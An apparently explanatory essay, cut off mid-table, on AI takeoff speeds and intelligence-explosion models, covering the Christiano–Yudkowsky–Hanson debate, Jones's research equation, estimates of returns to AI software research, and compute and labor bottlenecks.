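Each row of the table begins at the crossover, but *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) focuses on what happens before it. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI first. If the better AI could transform the world, the slightly worse one would also change it a great deal and speed up research. By the time anyone builds the better one, AI progress and the economy should already be moving very fast.

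Christiano calls this a "slow takeoff", which is misleading if taken literally. By his definition, a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it doubles within any one-year period. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, roughly four times the rate in Hanson's 15-year doubling, and the economy could double in a single year soon afterwards. Christiano also argues that a slower takeoff means faster progress overall, because AI would start to make a large difference earlier.

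The analogy with Fermi's reactor can also support Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff. Suppose each improvement leads to an average of *k* more. When *k* is 0.5, an improvement made by people leads to half an improvement, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two including the original. The total is ten when *k* is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. If *k* for AI research rises gradually, progress becomes ten times and then a hundred times faster before the loop can sustain itself, and the speedup would be obvious. If instead one discovery raises *k* from 0.3 to 1.2, progress goes from about 1.4 times the human rate to an explosion with very little in between.

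Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that an AI much better than people at AI research could improve very quickly. In a long written exchange in 2021, they disagreed about how AI's ability to make further AI progress without human input will develop. Christiano expects it to improve continuously. Yudkowsky thinks there is a level above which progress takes off, as it did when humans emerged from earlier hominids, and he doesn't expect progress below that level to give much idea of what happens above it. So they make different predictions about the last few years before superintelligence. Christiano expects AI to be transforming research and the economy by then, while Yudkowsky thinks it may still look like a useful tool.

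### How fast, how sudden and how concentrated

"Fast takeoff" often covers three different things: speed (how long the takeoff lasts), suddenness (how little acceleration comes beforehand to warn people), and concentration (how much of the gain stays with one developer). In 2008, Yudkowsky expected a high degree of all three. Hanson expected great speed after a transition of several years, spread over much of the economy. Christiano's position allows for great speed but not much suddenness, and he expects competing developers to be improving their AI at the same time.

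The developments of 2025 and 2026 count against a takeoff that begins with rounds of self-improvement lasting minutes or hours, because training a substantially better model still takes weeks or months. They are still compatible with a takeoff over months or a few years. Effective compute was already growing about tenfold a year with people doing most of the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. This forecast depends on how much further progress AI research can produce.

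So far, AI seems to have become useful for AI research gradually rather than suddenly, which favors Christiano. He predicted that weaker AI would help with this research before stronger AI existed, and it does. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that the best systems could already beat human experts at some AI research tasks when both had two hours, while people did better when they had longer. OpenAI's agents have also spread gradually from coding into other research work.

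Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the threshold he had in mind is still ahead. Anthropic's models are still much worse than skilled people at choosing research goals, which is closer to what he meant by doing AI theory than running experiments. Smooth progress so far doesn't rule out a jump once AI gets good at choosing those goals. But AI has already sped up research somewhat, so the jump would be smaller than Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

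The old picture of a fast takeoff has held up worst in its assumption that progress would be concentrated in one small project. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes this picture as a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with very little computing power builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. In practice, training a frontier model takes a large company and a huge number of chips. One contributor to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares the 2008 debate with later events, considers the importance of compute the big surprise for Yudkowsky. Several companies are also handing research over to AI at the same time, and most efficiency gains have come from many small changes, as Hanson expected of tools in general.

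Hanson was not entirely right either, since the cost of those chips keeps nearly everyone else from competing. A narrow lead among the few who remain could also widen if progress sped up. Suppose two companies' AIs improve at the same rate and one company is four weeks ahead. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 5 percent more capable than its rival's. If it doubles every week, the leader's AI is sixteen times as capable, unless the rival can copy the improvements as they come.

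## When does a feedback loop accelerate, and when does it fade?

Bostrom's formula divides the effort going into AI by the difficulty of improving it, but doesn't specify how either changes as AI improves. Economists who study research have an equation that quantifies both changes. Most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from that equation, and following the main results requires only school algebra.

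Let A stand for how good AI is on some scale, and dA/dt for the speed at which A is rising. In the simplest feedback loop, that speed depends on A itself:

dA/dt = k × A^p

A^p means A raised to the power p. The constant k sets the overall pace and is unrelated to the *k* of Fermi's reactor. The exponent p sets how strongly progress responds when AI gets better. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, so the speed quadruples if p is 2, doubles if p is 1, and stays the same if p is 0.

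Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on how long each doubling of A takes. Going from 200 to 400 is twice as far as going from 100 to 200, but A grows 2^p times as fast at every matching point. So each doubling takes 2 ÷ 2^p, or 2^(1 − p), times as long as the one before.

If p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last (41 percent longer at p = 0.5), so A keeps rising but its growth fades. If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed ratio, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, which is called singular growth.

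Even a p slightly above 1 is enough for A to reach infinity in a finite time. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through this case in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) and found that lowering p towards 1 delays the singularity but never prevents it. If p is 1.001 and the first doubling takes a year, A reaches infinity after 1,443 years.

### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

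To say anything about AI, a model needs some reason for p to have one value or another. Ord takes one from an equation for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labor and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two letters stand for the two things that hold research back.

λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6 they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas and all of them have to coordinate.

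β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web. This was an easy improvement, but nobody can make it a second time. If β is 0.5, then once A has doubled, the same team makes percentage gains at only 71 percent of its earlier rate.

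Dividing both sides of Jones's equation by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Growth depends on effort divided by difficulty, as in Bostrom's formula. Difficulty keeps rising, so growth fades if the number of researchers stays fixed. In Jones's account, technology has still grown steadily because the number of researchers has grown too.

An AI that can do research changes this, because it supplies labor as well as being the thing that the labor improves. Suppose A measures efficiency, meaning how much research an AI does with a given amount of computing power. If C is the compute available for running AI researchers, then

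L = C × A

When A doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation, with C held fixed and AI doing all the research, gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the simple feedback loop again, with k = δ × C^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The loop accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Ord's letter for this exponent is r. Most other writers keep r for the ratio λ ÷ β, the returns to software research, and that is what r means here. Either number can serve as the test, because, as Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, write it,

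p − 1 = λ − β = β × (r − 1)

Since β is positive, p is above 1 whenever r is above 1, and below 1 whenever r is below 1.

The ratio r is easier to interpret than p. Doubling the labor multiplies the numerator of the growth-rate formula by 2^λ, and A can then double r times before the denominator has grown by the same factor. A doubling of research effort is therefore enough for r doublings of efficiency at an unchanged pace, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce. If r is 2, a doubling of effort leads to two more doublings of effort, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.75, it leads to only three quarters of a doubling, and progress slows down.

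The amount of compute doesn't affect which of these happens, because C appears only in the constant k. In this model, more chips make any loop run faster, but they can't make a fading loop accelerate.

### Accelerating is not the same as fast

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as efficient, and the time they take depends on β:

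| β | r | p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | 1.8 months | 56 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 6.4 months | 90 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | The same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 42 months | 242 months |

At β = 0.5 the loop is past the threshold, and A mathematically reaches infinity, but not for almost 15 years. The first ten doublings take only a quarter less time than under ordinary exponential growth. Even with r at 2, a thousandfold gain takes more than four and a half years.

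The starting pace can matter more than the threshold, so passing the threshold does not by itself make progress fast. A loop that never passes it can still progress very fast for a while. Suppose a loop with β = 0.8 completes its first doubling in one month instead of twelve. It fades from the beginning, yet it completes ten doublings in 20 months. The accelerating loop in the top row takes 56 months, and it doesn't catch up until both have gained more than a hundred-thousandfold.

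The rows are also hard to tell apart early on, since the first three doublings take a total of 30, 34, 36 and 42 months. Li and colleagues ask how soon an observer could recognize an accelerating loop, using a model in which progress comes as separate improvements that arrive at random times. This randomness makes the date of the singularity uncertain but does not change the threshold. For illustration, they set p to 1.39 and start with growth equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months. If each improvement raises A by 1 percent, chance mostly averages out, and the singularity arrives after 15.5 to 17.9 months in 90 percent of cases. If each improvement doubles A, that range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months.

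Their observer sees every improvement arrive, knows how fast the loop started, and must distinguish steady growth from acceleration at a known rate, with a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If each improvement is 1 percent, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles A, the observer needs nine, which takes about 17 months and leaves less than two months. Outsiders see only occasional model releases and test scores, so they would probably need longer unless they had other evidence.

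### Can a million researchers work at once?

The model keeps λ the same no matter how many researchers there are. At λ = 0.6, a million times as much labor makes progress about 4,000 times as fast, and adding more labor can speed it up without limit. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. Adding any number of today's engineers to the team at a robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps can't start until others are finished.

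Trammell's alternative is a ceiling on how much research people or AIs can usefully do at the same time. Better tools for dividing up the work and combining the results, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents, raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, it doesn't affect the outcome. If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology improves, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises more slowly still, automating research may only move AI from one steady growth rate to a higher one.

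This means that in Trammell's model, r must still be above 1 for a loop to explode, but an r above 1 does not guarantee an explosion.

### How long each round takes

Each round of work in Trammell's factory takes time, which the basic equation leaves out. In the equation, every tiny gain in A immediately speeds up the next one.

Ord illustrates the problem with a simplified version of a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI then takes over designing them. The first doubling still takes two years, but the AI designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computers become infinitely fast after four years. In the basic model this is the case p = 2, which requires that researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1) and that ideas never get harder to find (β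 = 0).

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models people buying artificial researchers with a fixed yearly budget while the cost of computing falls. The larger the budget, the sooner total research capacity reaches infinity in the equations. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists combined, this takes under five years. If it buys a tenth as much, it takes about 11 years, and if it buys a hundredth, more than 21. Solomonoff cautioned that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and predicted only that capacity would grow by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years.

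For the simplified series to reach a singularity, its twentieth doubling would have to take two minutes, including the time to design, manufacture and install the new chips.

Ord's main result concerns the generation time, his term for how long one trip round the loop takes. If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible. For example, if every round takes six months, there are only two rounds in a year and twenty in a decade. As long as each round adds a finite amount to A, A is finite on every date, however fast the gains grow.

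Growth can still be faster than any exponential. Suppose each six-month round adds the square of A to A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in two and a half years. The first doubling takes six months, but by the fifth round A is doubling about every 17 days. If A grew continuously under the same rule instead of in rounds, it would reach infinity after the first six months.

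Ord then lets the generation time vary. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be what each round adds to A. A singularity occurs if both of these conditions hold, and only then:

- The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition.
- The gains add up to more than any limit: ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite. This is the boundlessness condition.

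A can grow without limit in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Rounds of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of a year, and so on, never total more than 1.65 years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, eventually total more than any number of years, even though they also shrink towards zero. The gains don't have to grow, because A still passes any limit if every round adds 1, or if the rounds add 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on.

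Far exceeding one condition does not make up for missing the other. Ord compares two loops. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the *n*th round takes very slightly less time and adds only 1/*n*. Only the second loop has a singularity, but if both start with A at 1, then after four rounds A has 620 digits in the first loop and is about 3 in the second. Whether a loop has a singularity depends on what it would do if it ran forever, so the theorem is a poor guide to which loop would be more dramatic in practice.

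Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed delay to Jones's equation, so that better AI helps with research only once a company has deployed it. Any delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of r. But if r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in every delay period. If r is 2 and the delay is six months, a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain six months later, and a trillionfold gain six months after that.

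A company whose monthly growth rate rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent is not necessarily heading for a singularity. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, the company's size would eventually grow faster than any exponential but would still be finite in every month.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

Growth of this kind does not require a delay. The equation with A^p leaves no room for it, since any p above 1 leads to infinity, but a slightly different smooth equation allows it:

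dA/dt = A × log A

Here the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises without limit but very slowly as A grows. A takes the same time to go from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 10,000, or from 10,000 to 100 million. This is called doubly exponential growth, because the exponent grows exponentially.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the idea of a technological singularity, preferred an equation of almost this form. Kurzweil (2005) derives it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* from the value of a network. Doubling the number of internet users makes the internet only slightly more valuable to each of them. Kurzweil estimates that the value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so the total value for A users rises as A × log A. Ord suggests a similar effect among AI researchers, who might each learn a little more as their number grows. Kurzweil also thought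 doubly exponential growth fitted the history of computing, and found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with limited matter and energy.

Ord thinks an explosion would more likely take the form of growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. Once rounds have some minimum length, every loop whose gains grow faster than in proportion to A produces this kind of growth. If progress were smooth, AI would land in this narrow zone only by coincidence, and a small amount of duplicated effort would be enough to push it out.

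### The reproduction number

λ and β stay constant in the basic model, but in a real company the strength of the loop changes as the AI and the organization change. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* measures that strength with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Gains amplify themselves when it is above 1:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

The letter *a* stands for how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of later research. χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose *a* is 2 and σ is 1. If 40 percent of the benefit survives, R is 0.8 and each gain leads to a smaller one. If the company improves its testing so that 60 percent survives, R rises to 1.2 and the loop crosses the threshold, even though the AI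 is no better than before.

In the basic model, λ corresponds to χ × *a* and β to σ, so R is the same as r, except that R describes the loop only at a particular moment. It can rise above 1 as AI takes over more of the work and then fall below 1 as the easier ideas run out. A new approach to building AI could later raise it again.

The delay before an improvement leads to better research limits how quickly gains are amplified. Even with unlimited researchers and chips, the effect of a small extra gain is multiplied by about R in each delay period, which is a growth rate of about ln R ÷ τ, where τ (tau) is the length of the delay. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the effect grows by a factor of 2.25 a year. Cutting the delay to three months would raise that factor to about 5. When R is just above 1, growth is very slow, so a company could cross that threshold without noticing any unusual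 acceleration.

Some simulations in the paper compare loops of different strengths, all with a six-month delay. Without feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years after that. With weak feedback, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence still comes 22 years sooner. In the strongest case, human-level AI arrives after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. These dates depend on assumed values and are not forecasts, but they show that a loop below the threshold can have a large effect, because small speedups add up over decades.

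Several loops can also cross the threshold together when none of them would alone. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's advances, through published papers or people changing jobs, the reproduction number for the pair is 1.1. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the economy. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

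### Infinity, efficiency and intelligence

None of these authors expects AI to become infinitely capable, and such equations do fail. The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad mentions corresponds to p = 2. According to Li and colleagues, it predicted an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026, a date that has now passed.

Ord expects the models of AI progress to fail at some point too, and thinks a likely cause is that each generation of improvements takes some minimum time. Revising a scaffold takes seconds, but the gains from that alone would soon run out, while developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. In Ord's account, growth would accelerate while AI shortened the generations, become a fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and level off as the possible improvements ran out.

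A might rise enormously before leveling off, but in most of these models it measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord says they describe an "efficiency explosion", or a "labour explosion", in which the same chips do the work of more and more researchers who are no cleverer than before. Tadepalli objects that this treats quantity as a substitute for quality. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

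Ord sees the efficiency models as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. This seems right for the speed of research, but unlimited efficiency would not guarantee AI that is better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, and extra compute might not help much with work that can't be checked this way.

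Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If A is the average number of tasks an AI completes between mistakes, it is 100 when the AI gets 99 percent of tasks right and 1,000 when it gets 99.9 percent right. It becomes infinite when the AI stops making mistakes on tasks of that kind, even though those tasks might not be very hard.

A loop could also be dangerous without accelerating. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speedup never grew, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

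Whether progress would keep accelerating still depends on whether r is above or below 1, and when r is close to 1, a small error in measuring λ or β can reverse the answer. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to efficiency research is 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

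## How much progress does more research buy?

The best-known evidence that research has diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity, the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. According to the summary by Chan, Winter and colleagues in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed substantially more research to keep up the same rate of progress.

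Thorstad's example of the chip industry, where steady progress came to need eighteen times as much research effort, comes from this work. The value of r is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. From 1971 to 2014, effort doubled about 4.2 times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That puts r at about 5, so the fall in research productivity does not by itself rule out a self-improvement loop.

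Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without stopping a self-improvement loop, as long as β stays below λ. In chip research, people had to supply the extra effort, so progress did not explode.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson report similar figures in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, with an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for AI chips from 2006 to 2022. Both are probably too high, because chip makers also cut costs by gaining experience and building bigger factories.

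### Estimating r for AI software

The usual method needs two measurements: how fast efficiency has grown, and how fast research effort has grown. If progress has been steady, Jones's equation implies that

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

For example, if efficiency doubles every 8 months and the number of researchers doubles every 12, r is 1.5.

Efficiency here is usually measured by the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson collect several estimates of how quickly efficiency doubles. For image recognition, OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months and Epoch AI found 9. For language models, Epoch AI's estimate is about 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14. These figures leave out most of the gains from post-training and better scaffolds, so Eth and Davidson settle on about 6 months.

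Research effort is harder to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated r for five kinds of software. For image recognition, it measured effort by counting the people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
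| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, and SAT solvers don't usually rely on deep learning. Image recognition is the closest of the five to today's AI, so Eth and Davidson give it the most weight. The reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much data a program needs, which is related to how much compute it needs but not the same.

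Chess has the best data, because ratings track each improvement instead of giving only an average growth rate. It is also the only field with a central estimate of r below 1. Erdil and colleagues warn that dividing one growth rate by the other would probably have overestimated r substantially for chess. Even their more careful method provides only weak evidence that effort caused the progress, since progress could also have attracted more effort. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, reduces all these results to a single figure of about 1.25, which doesn't show how much they vary.

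Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates upwards. Counting post-training and other improvements that multiply the gains from better training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and counting new abilities might double it again. Their best guess is an r of roughly 1 to 4. Adjusting upwards is reasonable, but the sizes of the adjustments are judgments rather than measurements.

### Simulating a software intelligence explosion

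A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 and adjust it in both directions:

- More efficient training also lets a company train a more capable model. They count this as a doubling of r, to 2.8.
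- Post-training improvements raise it to 4.
- Compute for experiments would stop growing, which lowers it to 3.
- Researchers have been able to pick off easy improvements each time hardware reached a new scale, and this would stop too. Replacing Epoch AI's doubling time of 9 months with OpenAI's 16 lowers r to 1.7.
- Some of the remaining improvements will be used up before AI can do all the research, which lowers r to 1.2.

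These adjustments nearly triple the measured value and then cut the result by 70 percent. The final figure is so close to the first mostly by coincidence. Davidson and Houlden use a wide range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Their simulation begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that this immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They based this range partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that overall AI progress would speed up by a factor of 2 to 20.

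Davidson and Houlden also set a limit on how good software can get in the simulation. They guess that training such an AI would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Human learning could itself be far more efficient, since people live too briefly to see much data and spend little of their time studying any one subject. They conclude that training efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten. In the model, r declines steadily as efficiency improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, after roughly a hundredfold gain, and progress begins to slow.

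They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| AI progress at the recent rate | Runs that fit it into one year | Runs that fit it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress is a lot, enough to separate GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3 model. Requiring each new model to be trained from scratch hardly changed the results. In a version where AI took over research gradually, the share of runs with ten years of progress in one year rose to about 30 percent, partly because that version starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

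The headline results depend little on r and more on Davidson and Houlden's guess about the initial speedup in software progress. They assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve at six times its recent rate, and fitting in ten years requires twenty times. The initial speedup is at least sixfold in 60 percent of draws from their assumed range, and at least twentyfold in 17 percent. The results are close to what this speedup would produce if it stayed constant for a year, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out.

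Chan and colleagues get a more dramatic result from a calculation that does depend on r. They find that if training efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months and r averages about 1.4, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But they use a λ of 1.4, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold speedup would take about three years.

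### Why efficiency estimates differ tenfold

Estimates of r depend heavily on the figure used for efficiency growth. Tadepalli compares four such figures, and the fastest annual rate is thirteen times the slowest. He also estimates that staff numbers at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Dividing each efficiency growth rate by the staff growth rate gives very different values of r. The ranges in the table reflect only the uncertainty in efficiency.

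| What is getting more efficient | Gain per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Running a language model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 (0.5 to 2.2) |
| Training a language model to a fixed level | 2.7-fold | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.1) |
| Training an image-recognition model to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | 1.1 (0.4 to 2.4) |
| Training a language model, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |

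The first figure is the most relevant, because efficiency in running models determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can run. But it is based on a short period and a small set of open-weight models, and researchers inferred it from prices, which can be misleading. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the level, but part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, pricing decisions, and small models that learn from larger ones.

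The last figure comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the differences to the amounts of compute that leading companies use. The innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only 2.6. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of the changes that depend on scale. It brings large gains with a lot of training compute and fairly small ones with little.

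Suppose a new design saves 10 percent of the compute in a small training run and 90 percent in a very large one. A company that can afford only small runs gets little from it. If the company later buys a thousand times as many chips, its measured efficiency jumps, though its researchers have had no new ideas. Some efficiency gains that seem to come from research therefore come from buying chips, and a self-improvement loop that had to run on a fixed number of chips would not get those gains.

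An r of 0.1 is still probably far too low as a forecast. The leading companies already train at enormous scale, so they would get the full benefit of a new design that works well at that scale and lose only the extra gains from growing further. Counting all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified gives an r of about 0.9, much closer to the other estimates.

### Who counts as a researcher?

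The other half of the calculation is just as uncertain. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) measures research effort by the number of published papers and gives central estimates of about 1.3 for image recognition and 1.9 for language models. The estimate for language models counts papers on language processing, but important ideas came from other fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let information skip parts of a network and owe much to work on image recognition.

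Ho and Whitfill also counted the staff and compute of OpenAI. Giving compute two thirds of the weight, they found that research inputs grew about 3.2-fold a year. They put the growth in training efficiency at about 3-fold a year, which makes r about 0.96. This method leaves out university researchers, whose work OpenAI also uses. Their number has probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the estimated growth in research inputs and raise r.

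The measure of research effort can affect r more than the choice of efficiency figure does. With language-model training efficiency rising 2.7-fold a year, r is 1.2 if research effort means staff at the leading companies and 0.9 if it means Ho and Whitfill's mixture of staff and compute. It is almost 5 if research effort means research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, a group that has grown by only about 23 percent a year.

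AI now makes this problem worse. The efficiency figures in the table all end by November 2025, when people still did most of the research. In 2026 the leading companies have handed much more of it to agents, so research effort has grown faster than the number of employees. Dividing this year's efficiency gains by staff growth alone will give an r that is too high. A better estimate would require companies to disclose, as Chan and colleagues recommend, how they split research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers.

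### Will r stay the same?

Even a perfectly measured average would not be enough, because r can change. Suppose research effort doubled four times in the past decade and efficiency doubled six times. The average r is 1.5. But if four of the six efficiency doublings came with the first two doublings of effort, r has fallen from 2 to 1. For most kinds of AI software, researchers have only an average growth rate, so they have to assume that progress was steady. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for steady progress weak, and suggest that progress may have sped up when companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

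There is a physical limit to how much a fixed set of chips can do, so r must eventually fall below 1. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this limit to be just above the level of the first AI that can do all AI research. People are presumably the first species intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent one possible. This is a good reason to expect plenty of room for improvement, but not to expect r to stay above 1 for most of the way. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could collapse long before software reaches its limit, perhaps because further gains need experiments too large for the available chips. They also acknowledge that returns could hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

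## Could scarce compute or human-only tasks hold the loop back?

Research needs chips for experiments and, for now, people. The estimates of r instead treat research effort as a single quantity that AI could supply without limit. If AI multiplied the rest of the work a thousandfold while the supply of chips or people stayed the same, progress might speed up much less than we would expect from r.

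The simplest case is a project whose steps have to happen one after another. Suppose it takes 100 days, including a ten-day training run that nobody can shorten. If AI does everything else ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and at a hundred times as fast it takes about 11. Even if everything else took no time, the training run would still take ten days, so AI can make the whole project at most ten times as fast.

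Real training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can partly avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly through post-training, and more efficient training gets a model to a given level of ability sooner. Nobody has direct evidence of how much time these workarounds save.

### How far can one input replace another?

Most research inputs are more flexible than that. A researcher short of chips can think harder about which experiment to run, and a company short of researchers can try more settings by brute force. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ in the reproduction number).

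Suppose compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company trying to keep its costs down will use about 20 percent more compute per researcher if σ is 2, and about 5 percent more if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, it won't change the mix, because it needs compute and researchers in fixed proportions, as a car factory needs one steering wheel per car.

This number also determines what happens when one input becomes unlimited and the other stays fixed. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and there is a ceiling that no amount of labor can exceed. The usual formula, with compute (K) and labor (L) equally important and both starting at 1, is

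research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. If K stays at 1, research effort can never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). Leaving duplicated effort aside, the speedups are:

| σ | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
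| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |

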